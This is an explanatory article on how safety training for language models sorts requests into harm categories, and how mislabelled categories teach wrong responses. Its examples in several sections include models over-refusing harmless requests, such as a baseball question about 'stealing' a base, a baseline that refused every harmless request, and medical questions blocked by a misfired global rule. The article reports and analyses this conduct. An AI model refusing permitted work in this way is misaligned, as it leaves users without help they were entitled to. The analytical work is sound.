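# Misclassified requests in category-based safety training of language models

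## How safety training sorts requests into policy categories

Category-based safety training teaches a large language model how to respond to requests that may lead to harm. The developer lists categories of harm, such as self-harm, violence and privacy, writes rules for each, and sorts the training requests by category. The model then learns to respond to each request according to the rules for its category. If a request is put in the wrong category, the model learns to apply the wrong rules to it. For example, it may learn to answer a frightened relative's question as if a stalker had asked it.

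### How a model learns to respond

A language model is first trained to predict text, learning from a vast quantity of writing which words tend to follow which. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B at this stage. Asked to continue "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced the right name, then moved on to an executive order, a gambling law and the privileges of farmers. Turning such a model into an assistant takes further training, called post-training, which includes safety training.

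One method is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects requests, each paired with a good response, and adjusts the model to make that response more probable given the request. (Formally, training lowers −log p(response | request), summed over all the pairs.) The model learns to imitate whatever responses the pairs contain.

Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of example answers. The model writes responses, which are scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score often comes from a reward model, which is trained on human comparisons to predict which responses people prefer. Safety pipelines often use a grader, a model that scores responses during training, usually with the written rules in its prompt. Unlike a reward model, a grader with rules in its prompt needs a person or a system to choose those rules.

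### Why separate harms get separate rules

General instructions leave a lot open to interpretation, even for people. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which annotators ranked possible responses to requests about self-harm. Some favoured responses that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help someone in another country.

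Mu and colleagues use two documents that are more exact. The content policy lists the harm categories and defines what falls under each. The behaviour policy sets out how the model should respond to each category, using three types of response: a hard refusal (a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help), a soft refusal (which declines but acknowledges the user's emotional state) and plain compliance. A category's specification is the part of these rules that covers that category, as shown to the model or the grader during training.

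A category is narrower than a topic. Under Mu and colleagues' example policy, the model should give a soft refusal to a user who expresses a wish to die, but should comply when a user asks for a story whose main character commits suicide. Both requests are about suicide, so a system that recognised only the topic would get one of them wrong.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, recommends very different replies to two requests that it wants models to decline. If a user asks about painless ways to commit suicide, the model should decline, express sympathy and point to a crisis line. If a user wants to multiply a tiny sample of a dangerous biological agent, the model should say only, "Sorry, I can't help with that." Swapping these replies would give a person in crisis a curt refusal and offer sympathy to someone who may be planning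 an attack.

OpenAI argues in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that even a capable model should have specific rules, not just an instruction to be helpful and safe, because it rarely knows the user's full situation and specific rules make its behaviour more predictable across similar requests. Outsiders can also dispute written rules, whereas a model given only the general instruction would draw every boundary itself. OpenAI concedes that explicit rules won't capture everything that matters. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of an instructor who asks students to attack a simple website hosted for the exercise. A model with a flat rule against writing cyberattacks would probably refuse to help. This problem comes from the rule itself, so it would remain even if every request reached the right category.

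### The pipeline, and where the label enters

Many recent pipelines follow a sequence that goes back to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), in which a model learns to reason about safety rules before it answers. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, set out its general form. Developers vary the details, but the usual order is this:

1. The developer collects requests, some harmful and some not. No category label exists yet, though a classifier may already shape the collection. Mu and colleagues suggest using an automatic moderation model to find safety-relevant requests, and a harmful request that such a model overlooks may never get in.
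2. A router attaches the label. "Router" here means whatever assigns a request to a category: a classifier, a language model with the category definitions in its prompt, or a person.
3. The label serves as a key for looking up the category specification. This is its first use. "Self-harm" brings up the self-harm rules and leaves the privacy rules in the drawer.
4. A capable model receives the request and the specification together, and writes out its reasoning followed by an answer. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, tell this model to cite the relevant rules and to "think of these policies as your memory, not as input from the user". The label's second use is to determine which rules there are to cite.
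5. A grader scores the reasoning and the answer, and the developer discards the weak ones. In Wang and colleagues' version the grader has the same category's rules in its prompt and marks down reasoning that brings in other rules. That makes a third use of the label. The grader checks whether the answer fits the label, and no later step checks whether the label fits the request.
6. The developer removes the specification from the prompt, leaving only the request, the reasoning and the answer. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses the term context distillation for generating data with rules in view and then training without them.
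7. Supervised fine-tuning on these examples teaches the model to produce the reasoning and the answer from the request alone.
8. Reinforcement learning follows in many pipelines. If the grader at this stage works from the category's specification, the label enters a fourth time. It need not. Pathmanathan and Huang score answers with a guard model, a separate model that labels requests or responses as safe or unsafe, and nothing in that design requires the label from step 2.

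Each request *x* has a label *k*, and each label has a specification *S(k)*. The generating model receives *x* and *S(k)* and produces reasoning *c* and an answer *r*. The model in training learns to produce *c* and *r* from *x* alone.

So the finished model never receives the label as an input, but the label does leave traces in *c*. In one of Wang and colleagues' published examples, a user who wants to harass or threaten some witnesses asks where they live or work. The reasoning applies the first section of the harassment policy and ends in a refusal. Training on this text gives a model practice both in refusing and in classifying such requests as harassment.

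Pathmanathan and Huang point out that a model will be slow if it needs the whole policy in every prompt, and may still overlook the instruction that applies. Training the model on the rules avoids the long prompt, but the model must later find the right rules without a label.

### Three places where sorting happens

Labelling the training data, in step 2, is one point at which a request gets a category. This happens before anyone uses the model, and the developer could in principle find and correct labelling mistakes in the dataset.

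Once the model is in use, it sorts requests through its own reasoning. Jin and colleagues note that the hazard category "is unknown at inference time", when a user's request arrives, so in their tests of rules in the prompt they had to supply the general rules instead of one category's. OpenAI published a sample of reasoning from its model o1 that shows this sorting in full. Using a simple letter-substitution code, a user asks for an untraceable way to take payments for a pornographic website, so that the police can't find the owner. No router has labeled the conversation with a category. The model reasons that running such a site might be legal, but it focuses on the user's wish to avoid the police, classifies the request as "illicit behavior" and decides to refuse.

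A developer can also run a separate classifier alongside the model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a two-stage arrangement for subjects such as biology and self-harm, in which small, fast classifiers pick out relevant content and a slower reasoning model then sorts it against a detailed taxonomy to determine how best to respond. A mistake here can change what one user receives, but it does not alter the model's parameters.

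Evidence about one of these places is only indirect evidence about the others. OpenAI describes its fast classifiers as "high-recall", meaning that they miss little but flag too much, which is tolerable because a second stage follows. How often they flag requests needlessly would be a poor guide to the share of wrong labels in a training set. Labellers also often work from a single request, while a classifier in a live product may have access to the whole conversation. A trained model might sort requests more accurately than the labels it learned from, if the mistakes were scattered and the model picked up the general pattern, or it might reproduce the mistakes. A benchmark of guard models can't show which of these happens.

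### Kinds of misrouting

Misrouting means assigning a request to the wrong category, or set of categories, under the content policy. Companies' policies differ, so the same label can be right at one company and wrong at another.

A *false alarm* puts a harmless request into a harm category. The *Model Spec* gives the example of a user who asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a one-metre radius. If nothing suggests that the user intends to build one, OpenAI wants the model to answer this as a geometry question. A router that reacted to the word "bomb" would send it to the weapons rules and could cause an over-refusal, which is a refusal of a request that the model should answer under the policy. Refusing the same calculation becomes appropriate once the user mentions buying the explosives.

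A *miss* is the opposite mistake, in which a harmful request gets no harm category. Requests that endanger only the person asking also count as harmful. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user has lost a job, can't pay the rent and asks where to buy a rope. Without a self-harm label, the model would naturally answer by suggesting a hardware shop.

In a *cross-category error*, the router identifies a request as harmful but assigns it to the wrong category of harm. Mu and colleagues' policy includes two similar sample requests that call for different responses. A request for the best way to kill someone without a weapon falls under criminal advice and gets a hard refusal, while a request for the most painless way to kill oneself falls under self-harm and gets a soft refusal. If the router confused them, the model would still refuse both, so a safety test that only counted refusals would not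 detect the error.

*Truncation* assigns a request that belongs to several categories to only one of them. Wang and colleagues illustrate their pipeline with a request for help writing a deceptive email to steal banking details, which their figure classifies under privacy. Their definition of criminal behaviour includes fraud, so that category seems to fit at least as well. The choice matters little here because the rules for both categories lead to a refusal, but truncation does more damage when the categories call for different replies.

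Most category lists also need a category for requests that fit nowhere else. Wang and colleagues call theirs "Other". They found that it contained harmless requests included by mistake in a collection of harmful ones, as well as borderline requests on which even people may disagree, such as questions about political controversies that different countries handle differently. They dropped the whole category from training. A request placed in "Other" is misclassified if it belonged under one of the listed harms. If the content policy has no category for it, the router classified it correctly and the policy is incomplete. In both cases, once the developer drops the request, the model learns nothing from it.

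### An invented request

Real examples tend to be either too easy or too gruesome for following a label through a pipeline. The request below is invented, and comes from no dataset or conversation log:

> How can I find out where my sister is staying? She left with her boyfriend and I think he hits her.

| Label | What the rules would have the model do |
|---|---|
| Privacy | Decline to help find where the sister is staying. Wang and colleagues' privacy rules give a request for a person's address as a case for refusal. Nothing in them calls for a word about the violence. |
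| Violence, including danger to other people | Treat the sister as possibly at risk and offer general safety advice: call the emergency services if the danger is immediate, contact a domestic violence helpline. These rules alone put no bar on helping with the search. |
| No harm category | Answer the question as asked: try her friends, look at her recent posts, check whether she still shares her phone's location. |

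The plain answer in the bottom row may be just what a worried brother needs, but it would equally help a violent relative whom the sister has fled and who has learned that a story about a boyfriend gets people to share information. Either person could have written the same two sentences. The best option seems to be a reply that withholds the search tips and offers the safety advice, which requires both sets of rules.

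Whether a router should return both labels depends on the content policy. Wang and colleagues define their violence category around threats, endorsements and instructions that facilitate physical harm. The writer does none of these, so on a strict reading "privacy" alone would be correct. But the *Model Spec* has a rule that the model should try to prevent imminent real-world harm when it identifies a dangerous situation, which plausibly covers a sister whose boyfriend hits her. If a developer's violence category includes people in danger as well as people planning to cause it, the request belongs to both privacy and violence, and a router that can return only one label will misroute it.

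## What published training pipelines do with the category label

Several developers and academic groups have described their safety training in enough detail to trace a label from the router to the trained model. Their pipelines differ in who attaches the label, whether a request like the one about the sister can have two labels, and how many later steps depend on the label. These descriptions provide good evidence of what a label controls, but much less evidence of how often it is right. Only one, OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards, directly compares the router's labels with people's.

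### A label that chooses the reward

Rule Based Rewards (Mu et al., 2024) describes its reward in enough detail to work out by hand what a wrong label would do. Its example content policy covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. Each area has one category for requests that the model should answer, such as summarising or classifying an unpleasant text, and one or two for requests that it should decline. Each of the nine categories leads to a hard refusal, a soft refusal or compliance. A request for malware and a hateful remark belong to different categories but share a response type, so confusing them would make little difference to training.

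The team used automated tools, including a moderation model it had trained, to select and label about 6,700 conversations for reinforcement learning. For a comparison model, annotators labelled the same conversations by hand. The human labels matched the automatic ones for 85% of the conversations automatically labelled "comply", 90% of those labelled as hard refusals and 96% of those labelled as soft refusals. The rule-based models learned only from the automatic labels.

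Those rates imply about 700 disagreements, or 12%, among the 5,871 conversations in the training split. In about 430 of them, the automatic label meant the model should answer and the human label meant it should refuse. In about 250, the reverse was true.

The 12% measures how often the router and the annotators disagreed on response type, not how often the router misrouted a request. The annotators had worked with similar policies for months, but some of the disagreements must be their errors. The comparison also misses routing errors that don't change the response type. If the router filed a piece of hate speech under criminal advice, both labels would lead to a hard refusal and the pair would count as agreement.

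Once a request has a response type, the type selects a list of features that a good response should or shouldn't have. Mu and colleagues call these features propositions. Each is a yes-or-no statement about the response, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A grader reads the request and the response and estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The pipeline combines these estimates into the probabilities of five classes: ideal, acceptable but flawed in style, unacceptable, illogical, and containing disallowed content. The total reward is

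R_tot(p, c) = R_rm(p, c) + Σ w_i φ_i(p, c)

Here *p* is the request (the prompt) and *c* is the response (the completion). R_rm is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Each φ_i is the grader's probability for a proposition or a class, and w_i is its weight. The label determines which propositions go into the sum and which class a response falls into, although it doesn't appear in the formula.

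One of the paper's sample requests asks for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in a baseball game, and the correct response type is compliance. Suppose a router raises a false alarm because of the word "stealing", files the request under criminal advice and marks it for a hard refusal. During reinforcement learning, the model generates two responses. One is "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and the other explains how to watch the pitcher and when to run.

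The hard-refusal rules require a short apology and a statement of inability, with nothing added. The refusal satisfies all of this, so an accurate grader rates it as ideal. A full answer is unacceptable under the same rules, however harmless it is. In a side experiment, Mu and colleagues set the class weights by hand: 1 for ideal, 1/3 for acceptable, −1/3 for unacceptable or illogical, and −1 for disallowed content. With those weights, and a grader that is certain and correct, the rule-based part of the reward comes out like this:

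| Response to the baseball question | Labelled "comply" | Labelled "hard refusal" |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | −1/3 | 1 |
| Full answer | 1 | −1/3 |

The answer would probably score higher on helpfulness, but under the wrong label it would win only if its helpfulness score were higher by more than 4/3. In another version of the experiment, the weights were ten times larger, which raises that threshold to more than 13.

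For the main experiments, Mu and colleagues fitted the weights to data. They generated four responses to each request, in a known order of quality, and for every pair in which response *a* should beat response *b* they minimised

max(0, 1 + R_tot(p, b) − R_tot(p, a))

This falls to zero only when *a* leads by at least 1. Since the total includes the helpfulness score, fitting adjusts the weights to put refusals ahead on requests marked for refusal, even where the helpfulness score favours an answer. That score was the only term that might have prevented a refusal of the baseball question.

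The label also affects supervised fine-tuning, which comes before reinforcement learning. The model learns to imitate the best of the four generated responses, which for the mislabelled baseball question would be a refusal. Generating these responses might also have exposed the error. For a request marked for hard refusal, one response must contain disallowed content, and automatic filters check that it does. No sensible answer about baseball would pass, so repeated failures would be a reason to review the label. The paper describes regenerating responses that fail the check, but doesn't mention reviewing the label.

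In this design, missing a harmful request does less damage than flagging a harmless one. Disallowed content counts against a response under all three response types, so a model that wrote malware would lose reward even if the router had marked the request "comply", provided the grader recognised the malware. The design has no similar safeguard for a harmless answer to a request wrongly marked for refusal.

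A cross-category error can penalise a reply for offering what the user needs. Soft refusals are required to encourage the user to seek professional help, but this is undesired in hard refusals. If the router classified "I want to end it all" as a request for criminal advice, suggesting that the user talk to a doctor would lower the reply's score.

In a human evaluation, the rule-based model reached an F1 score of 97.1, compared with 91.7 for the model trained on human safety feedback and 95.8 for a model trained only to be helpful. This F1 score combines the percentage of responses free of disallowed content with the percentage of requests deserving an answer that the model did not refuse. The rule-based model scored about 97% on both. The human-feedback model produced no disallowed content in this test, but it refused about 15% of the requests it should have answered.

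Team members chose the right response type for each test request by hand, so any bad habits the model picked up from automatic labels should have lowered its score. That is some reassurance about false alarms, although many of the harmless test requests came from XSTest, a public set of questions with alarming words but obviously innocent meanings ("How can I kill a Python process?"). The test is weaker for misses, because the other requests came from a public collection of chatbot conversations that the team had filtered with its own moderation model. A kind of harmful request that the moderation model consistently overlooked would rarely appear in either the training data or the test.

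The first version of the human-feedback baseline refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. Mu and colleagues traced this to the comparison data, in which annotators had included a refusal as an example of a bad response for only a third of the requests that deserved an answer. They added more such examples and retrained the model. Over-refusal can therefore come from gaps in the training examples, so it doesn't by itself show that a router made mistakes.

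The paper also reports how accurately the grader judged propositions about responses, such as whether one contained an apology. Measured against 518 responses that researchers had labelled by hand, the grader's mean accuracy rose from 43.8% for the smallest model to 93.6% for the largest. These figures are separate from routing accuracy, though the two are easy to confuse. In the baseball example, the refusal earned the higher reward even though the grader made no mistakes.

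### A label that selects the rules to reason from

In deliberative alignment, the label determines which specification a model reads before it reasons. OpenAI generated the training examples with a reasoning model that it had trained to be helpful, without any safety data.

The company presents the absence of human-written answers as a major advantage. It generates its training data automatically from the specifications and a set of "safety-categorized prompts", so the categories are an input to the method. The company's announcement doesn't include who or what assigned the categories, or how anyone checked them.

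OpenAI kept that arrangement in later work. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe GPT-5's training, which rewards responses for being safe and useful instead of for correctly refusing or complying. They write that, as in deliberative alignment, "we assume that every prompt has an associated safety category". Both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning use that category's specification. The assumption is reasonable in a paper about something else, but it means the paper does not test whether the labels are accurate.

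A wrong category could also affect both stages of deliberative alignment, because the same reward model, with access to the specification, filters the fine-tuning examples and then supplies the reward in reinforcement learning.

How much a wrong label could distort the model's response depends on what each specification contains, and the announcement describes them only as "tailored to safety categories". Take the request about the sister, labelled "privacy". If the specification contained only privacy rules, nothing in it would direct the model to address the boyfriend's violence. The model would have to raise the danger unprompted, before it had received any safety training. A specification that also summarised the other categories in a line or two would at least indicate that different rules might apply. The model would still lack the detail to follow those rules closely, so the summaries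 would only reduce the effect of the wrong label.

OpenAI compared the resulting model, o1, with GPT-4o and other models of the time. The company reports that o1 was better both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones, and that the training carried over to unfamiliar situations. The tests measure only the finished model's answers, so they can't show whether the labels were accurate or the model learned the general pattern despite some inaccurate ones.

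Researchers outside OpenAI have had to build their own router to assign requests to categories. For their replication, Jin and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort requests from BeaverTails-30K, an open dataset, into twelve hazard categories. Each category has its own specification, with objectives, rules, defaults and guidance on style. A model then wrote reasoning and answers under these specifications, and GPT-4o filtered out the poor ones, leaving 500 examples.

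GPT-4o both assigns the categories and judges the results, so the two judgements aren't independent. If it tends to misclassify a certain kind of request when sorting, it may well make the same mistake when filtering. The small size of the dataset adds to the risk. If the 500 examples were spread evenly over twelve categories, each category would have about 42, so five requests with the same wrong label would make up about an eighth of the training examples for that category.

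### A label that decides which examples survive

STAR-1, the open dataset introduced earlier, started out much larger. Wang and colleagues gathered 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources, some written by people, some by language models and some from templates. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates left 40,961. GPT-4o then sorted these into eight categories:

- harassment, hate and discrimination
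- sexual content
- violence and physical harm
- self-harm
- illicit and criminal behaviour
- misinformation
- privacy and personal data
- intellectual property violations

The pipeline did not train on requests that GPT-4o labeled "Other". It used the label on each remaining request to select one of eight policies, each with an objective and a list of rules and responses.

GPT-4o could assign an instruction to "one or more" categories, but the later steps suggest that it normally assigned one. The sorting turned 41,000 instructions into 41,000 pairs of an instruction and a category. If many instructions had been paired separately with several categories, there would be noticeably more pairs than instructions. A pair could in principle hold two categories, but the formula that later balances the dataset refers to each example's safety category in the singular, so any extra labels may have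 been of little use.

For example, Wang and colleagues label the request for an email to steal banking details only as "privacy", although it also fits their definition of criminal behaviour. With the privacy policy in its prompt, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 writes that the request breaks a privacy rule and refuses it. The refusal is correct, so a developer who checked only the answers would find nothing wrong.

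Suppose DeepSeek-R1 had instead reasoned that this was fraud and cited the rules on crime. GPT-4o scores each example from 0 to 10 on safety, accuracy of reasoning, and keeping to the assigned policy, and the filter keeps only examples that score 10 on all three. Reasoning about fraud would lose points for departing from the assigned policy, so the filter would discard the better explanation and keep the one that treats a phishing email as a privacy matter.

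This filter kept only 2,368 of about 41,000 examples, or roughly 6%. It must have removed some mislabelled requests, since rules that plainly don't fit a request tend to produce strained reasoning. If GPT-4o had classified the phishing email as self-harm, DeepSeek-R1 would have been unlikely to write anything that earned full marks. The filter probably removes obvious labelling errors more often than plausible ones, and it can't correct either kind, because GPT-4o scores the example without assigning it a new category.

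The label has one more job in this pipeline, which is to balance the final dataset. To get from 2,368 examples to 1,000, Wang and colleagues gave each example a discard score:

P_discard = p_s × p_c

Here p_s is the share of the dataset that comes from the example's source, and p_c is the share in its category. An example whose source makes up 20% of the data and whose category makes up 30% scores 0.06. The score is zero unless both shares are at least average. The procedure removes the example with the highest score, recalculates and repeats.

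Discarding more examples from larger categories keeps common categories from crowding out rare ones, as long as the labels are right. If GPT-4o had labelled many phishing requests as privacy, the privacy category would have appeared to contain more privacy requests than it did. The procedure would then have been more likely to discard examples from it, including genuine privacy requests about home addresses or medical records. A wrong label can therefore affect which correctly labelled requests the model learns from.

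Training on the 1,000 examples left after filtering raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average share of safe responses across four benchmarks from 45.4% to 93.3%. A guard model scored each response as safe or unsafe, so a refusal to write the phishing email counts as a success even if the model cites the wrong policy. The benchmarks can measure whether the model refuses more harmful requests, but they were not designed to test whether it classifies those requests correctly.

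Pathmanathan and Huang also reused the original project's full collection of about 41,000 labelled requests to study 42 combinations of a model that writes the reasoning and a model that learns from it. They filtered with a guard model, which removes the pressure to cite only the assigned rules, but the label still determines which rules the model writing the reasoning reads. A consistent error in GPT-4o's sorting could therefore affect all 42 combinations, and agreement between their results would not rule it out.

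### A label that the model writes itself

The pipelines described so far use a label to produce training data and then remove it. Si, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Alignment*, instead train the model to write out the label each time it answers. Their system, PACT, is a version of the small open model Qwen3-8b. It begins with a short passage that assesses the risk, names a category and states the action it will take. The action is "comply" (answer), "reject" (refuse briefly) or "guide" (decline the harmful part and steer the user towards something constructive).

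Training lowers −log p(path, response | request, policy), where the path is that short passage, so the model learns to write the category as well as the response. People can then read which category the model chose, which is an advantage over having to guess it from the model's answers. Si and colleagues list "label misclassification" as one of three kinds of error that the written passages reveal, along with looking up the wrong rule for a label and failing to carry out the stated action. They don't report how often each occurs.

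PACT uses two policies. The global policy, which the model learns in training, lists 18 serious dangers, from child sexual exploitation and biological weapons to money laundering. It also has a label for safe requests and a fallback for risks that fit nowhere else. The user policy comes from whoever deploys the model, for example a company running a medical chatbot or a game. It covers milder subjects, such as gambling, horror fiction and general medical information, and sets an action for each.

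The model checks the global policy first. If it finds one of the 18 dangers, it takes the global action and skips the user policy. Si and colleagues call this an early exit. The global action can be "guide" or "reject" but never "comply", so a company can't configure the model to help with weapons.

Under this arrangement, the user policy cannot correct a false alarm at the global stage. Si and colleagues contrast a question about how morphine works in pain management with a request for instructions to synthesise fentanyl at home. A medical chatbot should answer the morphine question, and its operator may well have set general medical information to "comply". But if the model mistakes the question for one about producing hard drugs, which the global policy lists under serious crimes, the operator's setting is never applied. The user policy may still block a request that wrongly passes the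 global check, but only if the operator has included a category that fits.

The fallback label also differs from "Other" in STAR-1, which removed unclassifiable requests from the dataset. PACT keeps them and checks them against the user policy. If the model finds no risk there either, it returns to the global policy to determine its action. The fallback is defined very broadly and includes ambiguous wording, borderline violations and "cross-domain hybrid risks". The definitions therefore allow a request that combines two dangers to get either two specific labels or the single fallback.

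PACT does allow several labels. When their actions conflict, the model applies a priority order that is set in advance and included in the operator's instructions. Suppose an operator's policy says to reject requests for someone's whereabouts and to guide people who mention violence at home. The brother's request about his sister gets both labels. He receives safety advice if "guide" ranks higher, but a brief refusal if "reject" does, even though the model correctly recognised that his sister might be in danger. Multiple labels prevent truncation when the model classifies the request, but much the same information can still be lost when it chooses a single action.

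Si and colleagues used Qwen3-8b to label PACT's training data, then trained the same model on those labels. They count this as a strength because the method needs neither human annotators nor a more capable teacher model. But it also means that no other model or person checks the labels. If Qwen3-8b consistently misclassifies a kind of request, it is trained to treat its own mistake as the correct answer.

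The instructions for this task could themselves cause consistent errors, in the same direction and on the same kinds of request. Qwen3-8b was told to ignore "scenario packaging", such as academic research, fiction or news reporting, and to work out what the request would ultimately make a model produce. This is a sensible defence against people who disguise a request for a bomb recipe as a scene in a novel, but many requests from novelists and journalists are genuine. OpenAI's example policy puts fiction about self-harm in a category that calls for compliance. A labeller that ignores the fictional frame is more likely to mislabel such a request as a self-harm risk.

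Such labels can be arguable. In one published example, the request is for a speech that presents a cultural taboo as "primitive" to justify colonial-style exploitation. PACT classifies it as incitement of violence against groups, which leads to the early exit. That category covers inciting or promoting violence, but the request doesn't mention violence. The fallback would fit, and so perhaps would a category for cultural taboos that Si and colleagues wrote for the user policy and held back for testing. As with the banking email, few people would object to the response, which declines and explains why. The label matters more when an operator has chosen a different action for the category that the model didn't choose.

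Si and colleagues report no accuracy for the category labels, though they could have estimated it. About 432,000 of their roughly 573,000 training examples began as requests that another model wrote for a particular category. Comparing that intended category with the label Qwen3-8b assigned would have pointed to the categories most worth checking by hand. The rate of disagreement would not have been a true error rate, because some mismatches would come from requests that did not fit their intended category.

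The experiments give indirect evidence that the written label matters. In one test, 5,361 requests fell into five user-policy categories that were absent from training, and the experimenters randomly set the action for each request to "comply" or "guide". They scored each response from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and made the score negative if the response was unsafe. PACT averaged 0.557, compared with 0.234 for a version trained without the written classification. On requests set to "comply", PACT scored 0.885, and the best of the other models scored 0.541. PACT must have recognised the unfamiliar categories fairly often to score this well, but the score mixes helpfulness with safety, so it can't be converted into a percentage of correct labels.

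Those scores also leave out some possible false alarms. About 7% of the requests in the tests of operators' settings triggered the global policy, and Si and colleagues excluded them from the calculation on the grounds that the operator's settings no longer applied. For these requests they report only whether the response was safe. Some of the requests will have been dangerous, but others may have been harmless ones about satire or gambling that the model mistook for something worse, and refusing those would have counted as safe.

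Si and colleagues warn that if the model misclassifies the risk, the error "inevitably corrupts downstream actions". In their training data, the response always matches the stated action. This makes the model more predictable when the label is right, but it also means a wrong label leaves little chance of a good response.

### The pipelines compared

The table lists the pipelines in order of publication. Its last column covers steps that could limit the harm from a wrong label, whether or not the developers intended them to.

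| Pipeline | Who assigns the label | More than one label? | What the label controls | What could limit an error later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule Based Rewards (Mu and colleagues) | Automated tools, including a moderation model | One response type per request | The example to imitate and the features that earn reward | For a miss, the penalty on disallowed content; for a false alarm, only the helpfulness score |
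| Deliberative alignment (OpenAI) | Not described in the announcement | One category per request, as OpenAI later described it | The rules in the prompt and the rules used for filtering and reward | Possibly the specification itself, if it mentions other categories |
| STAR-1 (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-4o | Allowed, but later steps appear to expect one | The rules in the prompt, the rules used for scoring and the balance of the dataset | The scorer can discard an example but not relabel it |
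| Replication of deliberative alignment (Jin and colleagues) | GPT-4o | One category per request | The rules in the prompt | GPT-4o can discard an example but not relabel it |
| PACT (Si and colleagues) | Qwen3-8b for the training data, then the trained model itself | Yes, but priority rules choose one action | The category that the model learns to write, and its action | For a miss, the user policy; for a false alarm at the global stage, nothing |
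| Reuse of the STAR-1 labels (Pathmanathan and Huang) | GPT-4o, through the earlier dataset | As in STAR-1 | The rules in the prompt | A guard model can discard unsafe responses without using the label |

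## How a wrong category label changes what the model is taught

In every pipeline in the table above, a mislabeled request gets the wrong rules. The damage depends on which categories the router confuses, how common those requests are and how much the categories' rules differ. A short formula combines these three factors.

### The cost of a wrong label

Let *p_i* be the share of training requests whose true category is *i*. Let *C_ij* be the chance that the router gives label *j* to a request from category *i*. These chances form a table called a confusion matrix, with a row for each true category and a column for each label, and every row adds up to 1. Let *L_ij* be the cost of applying category *j*'s rules to a request from category *i*, with *L_ii* = 0. The expected cost per request is

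Σ_i Σ_j p_i C_ij L_ij

"No harm category" counts as a category here, so the formula covers false alarms and misses as well as cross-category errors.

The developer has to decide how heavily to weigh each kind of error, and the weights can differ. Most people would consider curtly refusing someone in crisis much worse than sympathizing with a fraudster.

A wrong label does no harm when the right and wrong categories call for the same response. In their main experiments, Si and colleagues set PACT's action for all 18 global dangers to "guide", so a model that mistook money laundering for another of the 18 would still take the right action. If the model also learns to imitate reasoning, the wrong label does slight harm, because the model practises citing the wrong rules. Plain accuracy gives every wrong label the same weight, regardless of how much harm it does.

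Suppose a developer has 1,000 training requests, and the policy calls for a plain refusal of illicit and privacy requests but a refusal with support for self-harm. The router is right on 95% of the illicit requests, 95% of the privacy requests and 80% of the self-harm requests. (These figures are invented. Measured error rates come from the benchmark studies in the next section.)

| True category | Requests | Labelled correctly | Labelled wrongly | Response taught for the wrongly labelled requests |
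|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit | 600 | 570 | 30, as privacy | Plain refusal, which is correct |
| Privacy | 300 | 285 | 15, as illicit | Plain refusal, which is correct |
| Self-harm | 100 | 80 | 20, as illicit | Plain refusal, which leaves out the support |

The router makes 65 errors, for an overall accuracy of 93.5%. Forty-five of the errors are harmless, but the other 20 train the model to give the wrong response to a fifth of the self-harm requests. If each of these 20 errors has a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.02 per request.

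Suppose a new router classifies 99% of the illicit and privacy requests correctly but only 60% of the self-harm requests. Overall accuracy rises to 95.1%, but misrouted self-harm requests double to 4% of all requests. A developer who chose between the routers on accuracy would pick the worse one.

A reviewer who sampled only the requests labelled "self-harm" would also miss the errors, because all 80 requests that the original router gave that label are about self-harm. The 20 missing self-harm requests are among the 605 labelled "illicit", where they make up about one in thirty.

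### Scattered errors and blind spots

The formula measures the negative effects of what the model learns from its training data, and what it learns from 20 wrong examples depends on which 20 they are.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between random errors, which vary unpredictably between texts, and systematic errors, which consistently go in one direction. Its examples of systematic errors include a language model misclassifying certain topics or doing worse on certain writing styles.

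If the 20 errors are scattered at random, then for almost any way of expressing a wish to die, the model is trained on about four supportive replies for each curt refusal, and the correct examples can outweigh the errors. But if the errors are all the self-harm requests that use slang like "unalive", the model is trained only on curt refusals for those requests. The confusion matrix and expected loss are the same in both cases, but in the second the router has a blind spot, a kind of request it consistently misclassifies.

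Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, proved when a correct majority is enough. They consider two categories, here self-harm and illicit. Let η(x) be the chance that request *x* truly belongs to self-harm, which is close to 1 for a clear case and near 1/2 for an ambiguous one. Let f(x) be the chance that the label on *x* is flipped, whichever category is the true one. The chance that *x* carries the label "self-harm", written η̄(x), then satisfies

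η̄(x) − 1/2 = (1 − 2f(x)) × (η(x) − 1/2)

As long as f(x) is below 1/2, both sides of the equation have the same sign as η(x) − 1/2. The more common label is then still correct, and with enough data the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the true ones. With scattered errors, f is 0.2 and a clear self-harm request gets the right label 80% of the time. In the slang case, f is 1 and the label is always wrong. The condition has to hold for each request, so an average error rate of 20% is not enough to guarantee the right result. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) also requires labels to be informative for every input, not merely on average.

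Noisy labels can make a classifier worse even when the condition holds. Menon and colleagues show that a classifier's shortfall on the true labels can be up to 1/(1 − 2f) times its shortfall on the noisy ones, where *f* is the highest flip rate for any input. That factor is about 1.7 when *f* is 0.2 and 10 when it is 0.45.

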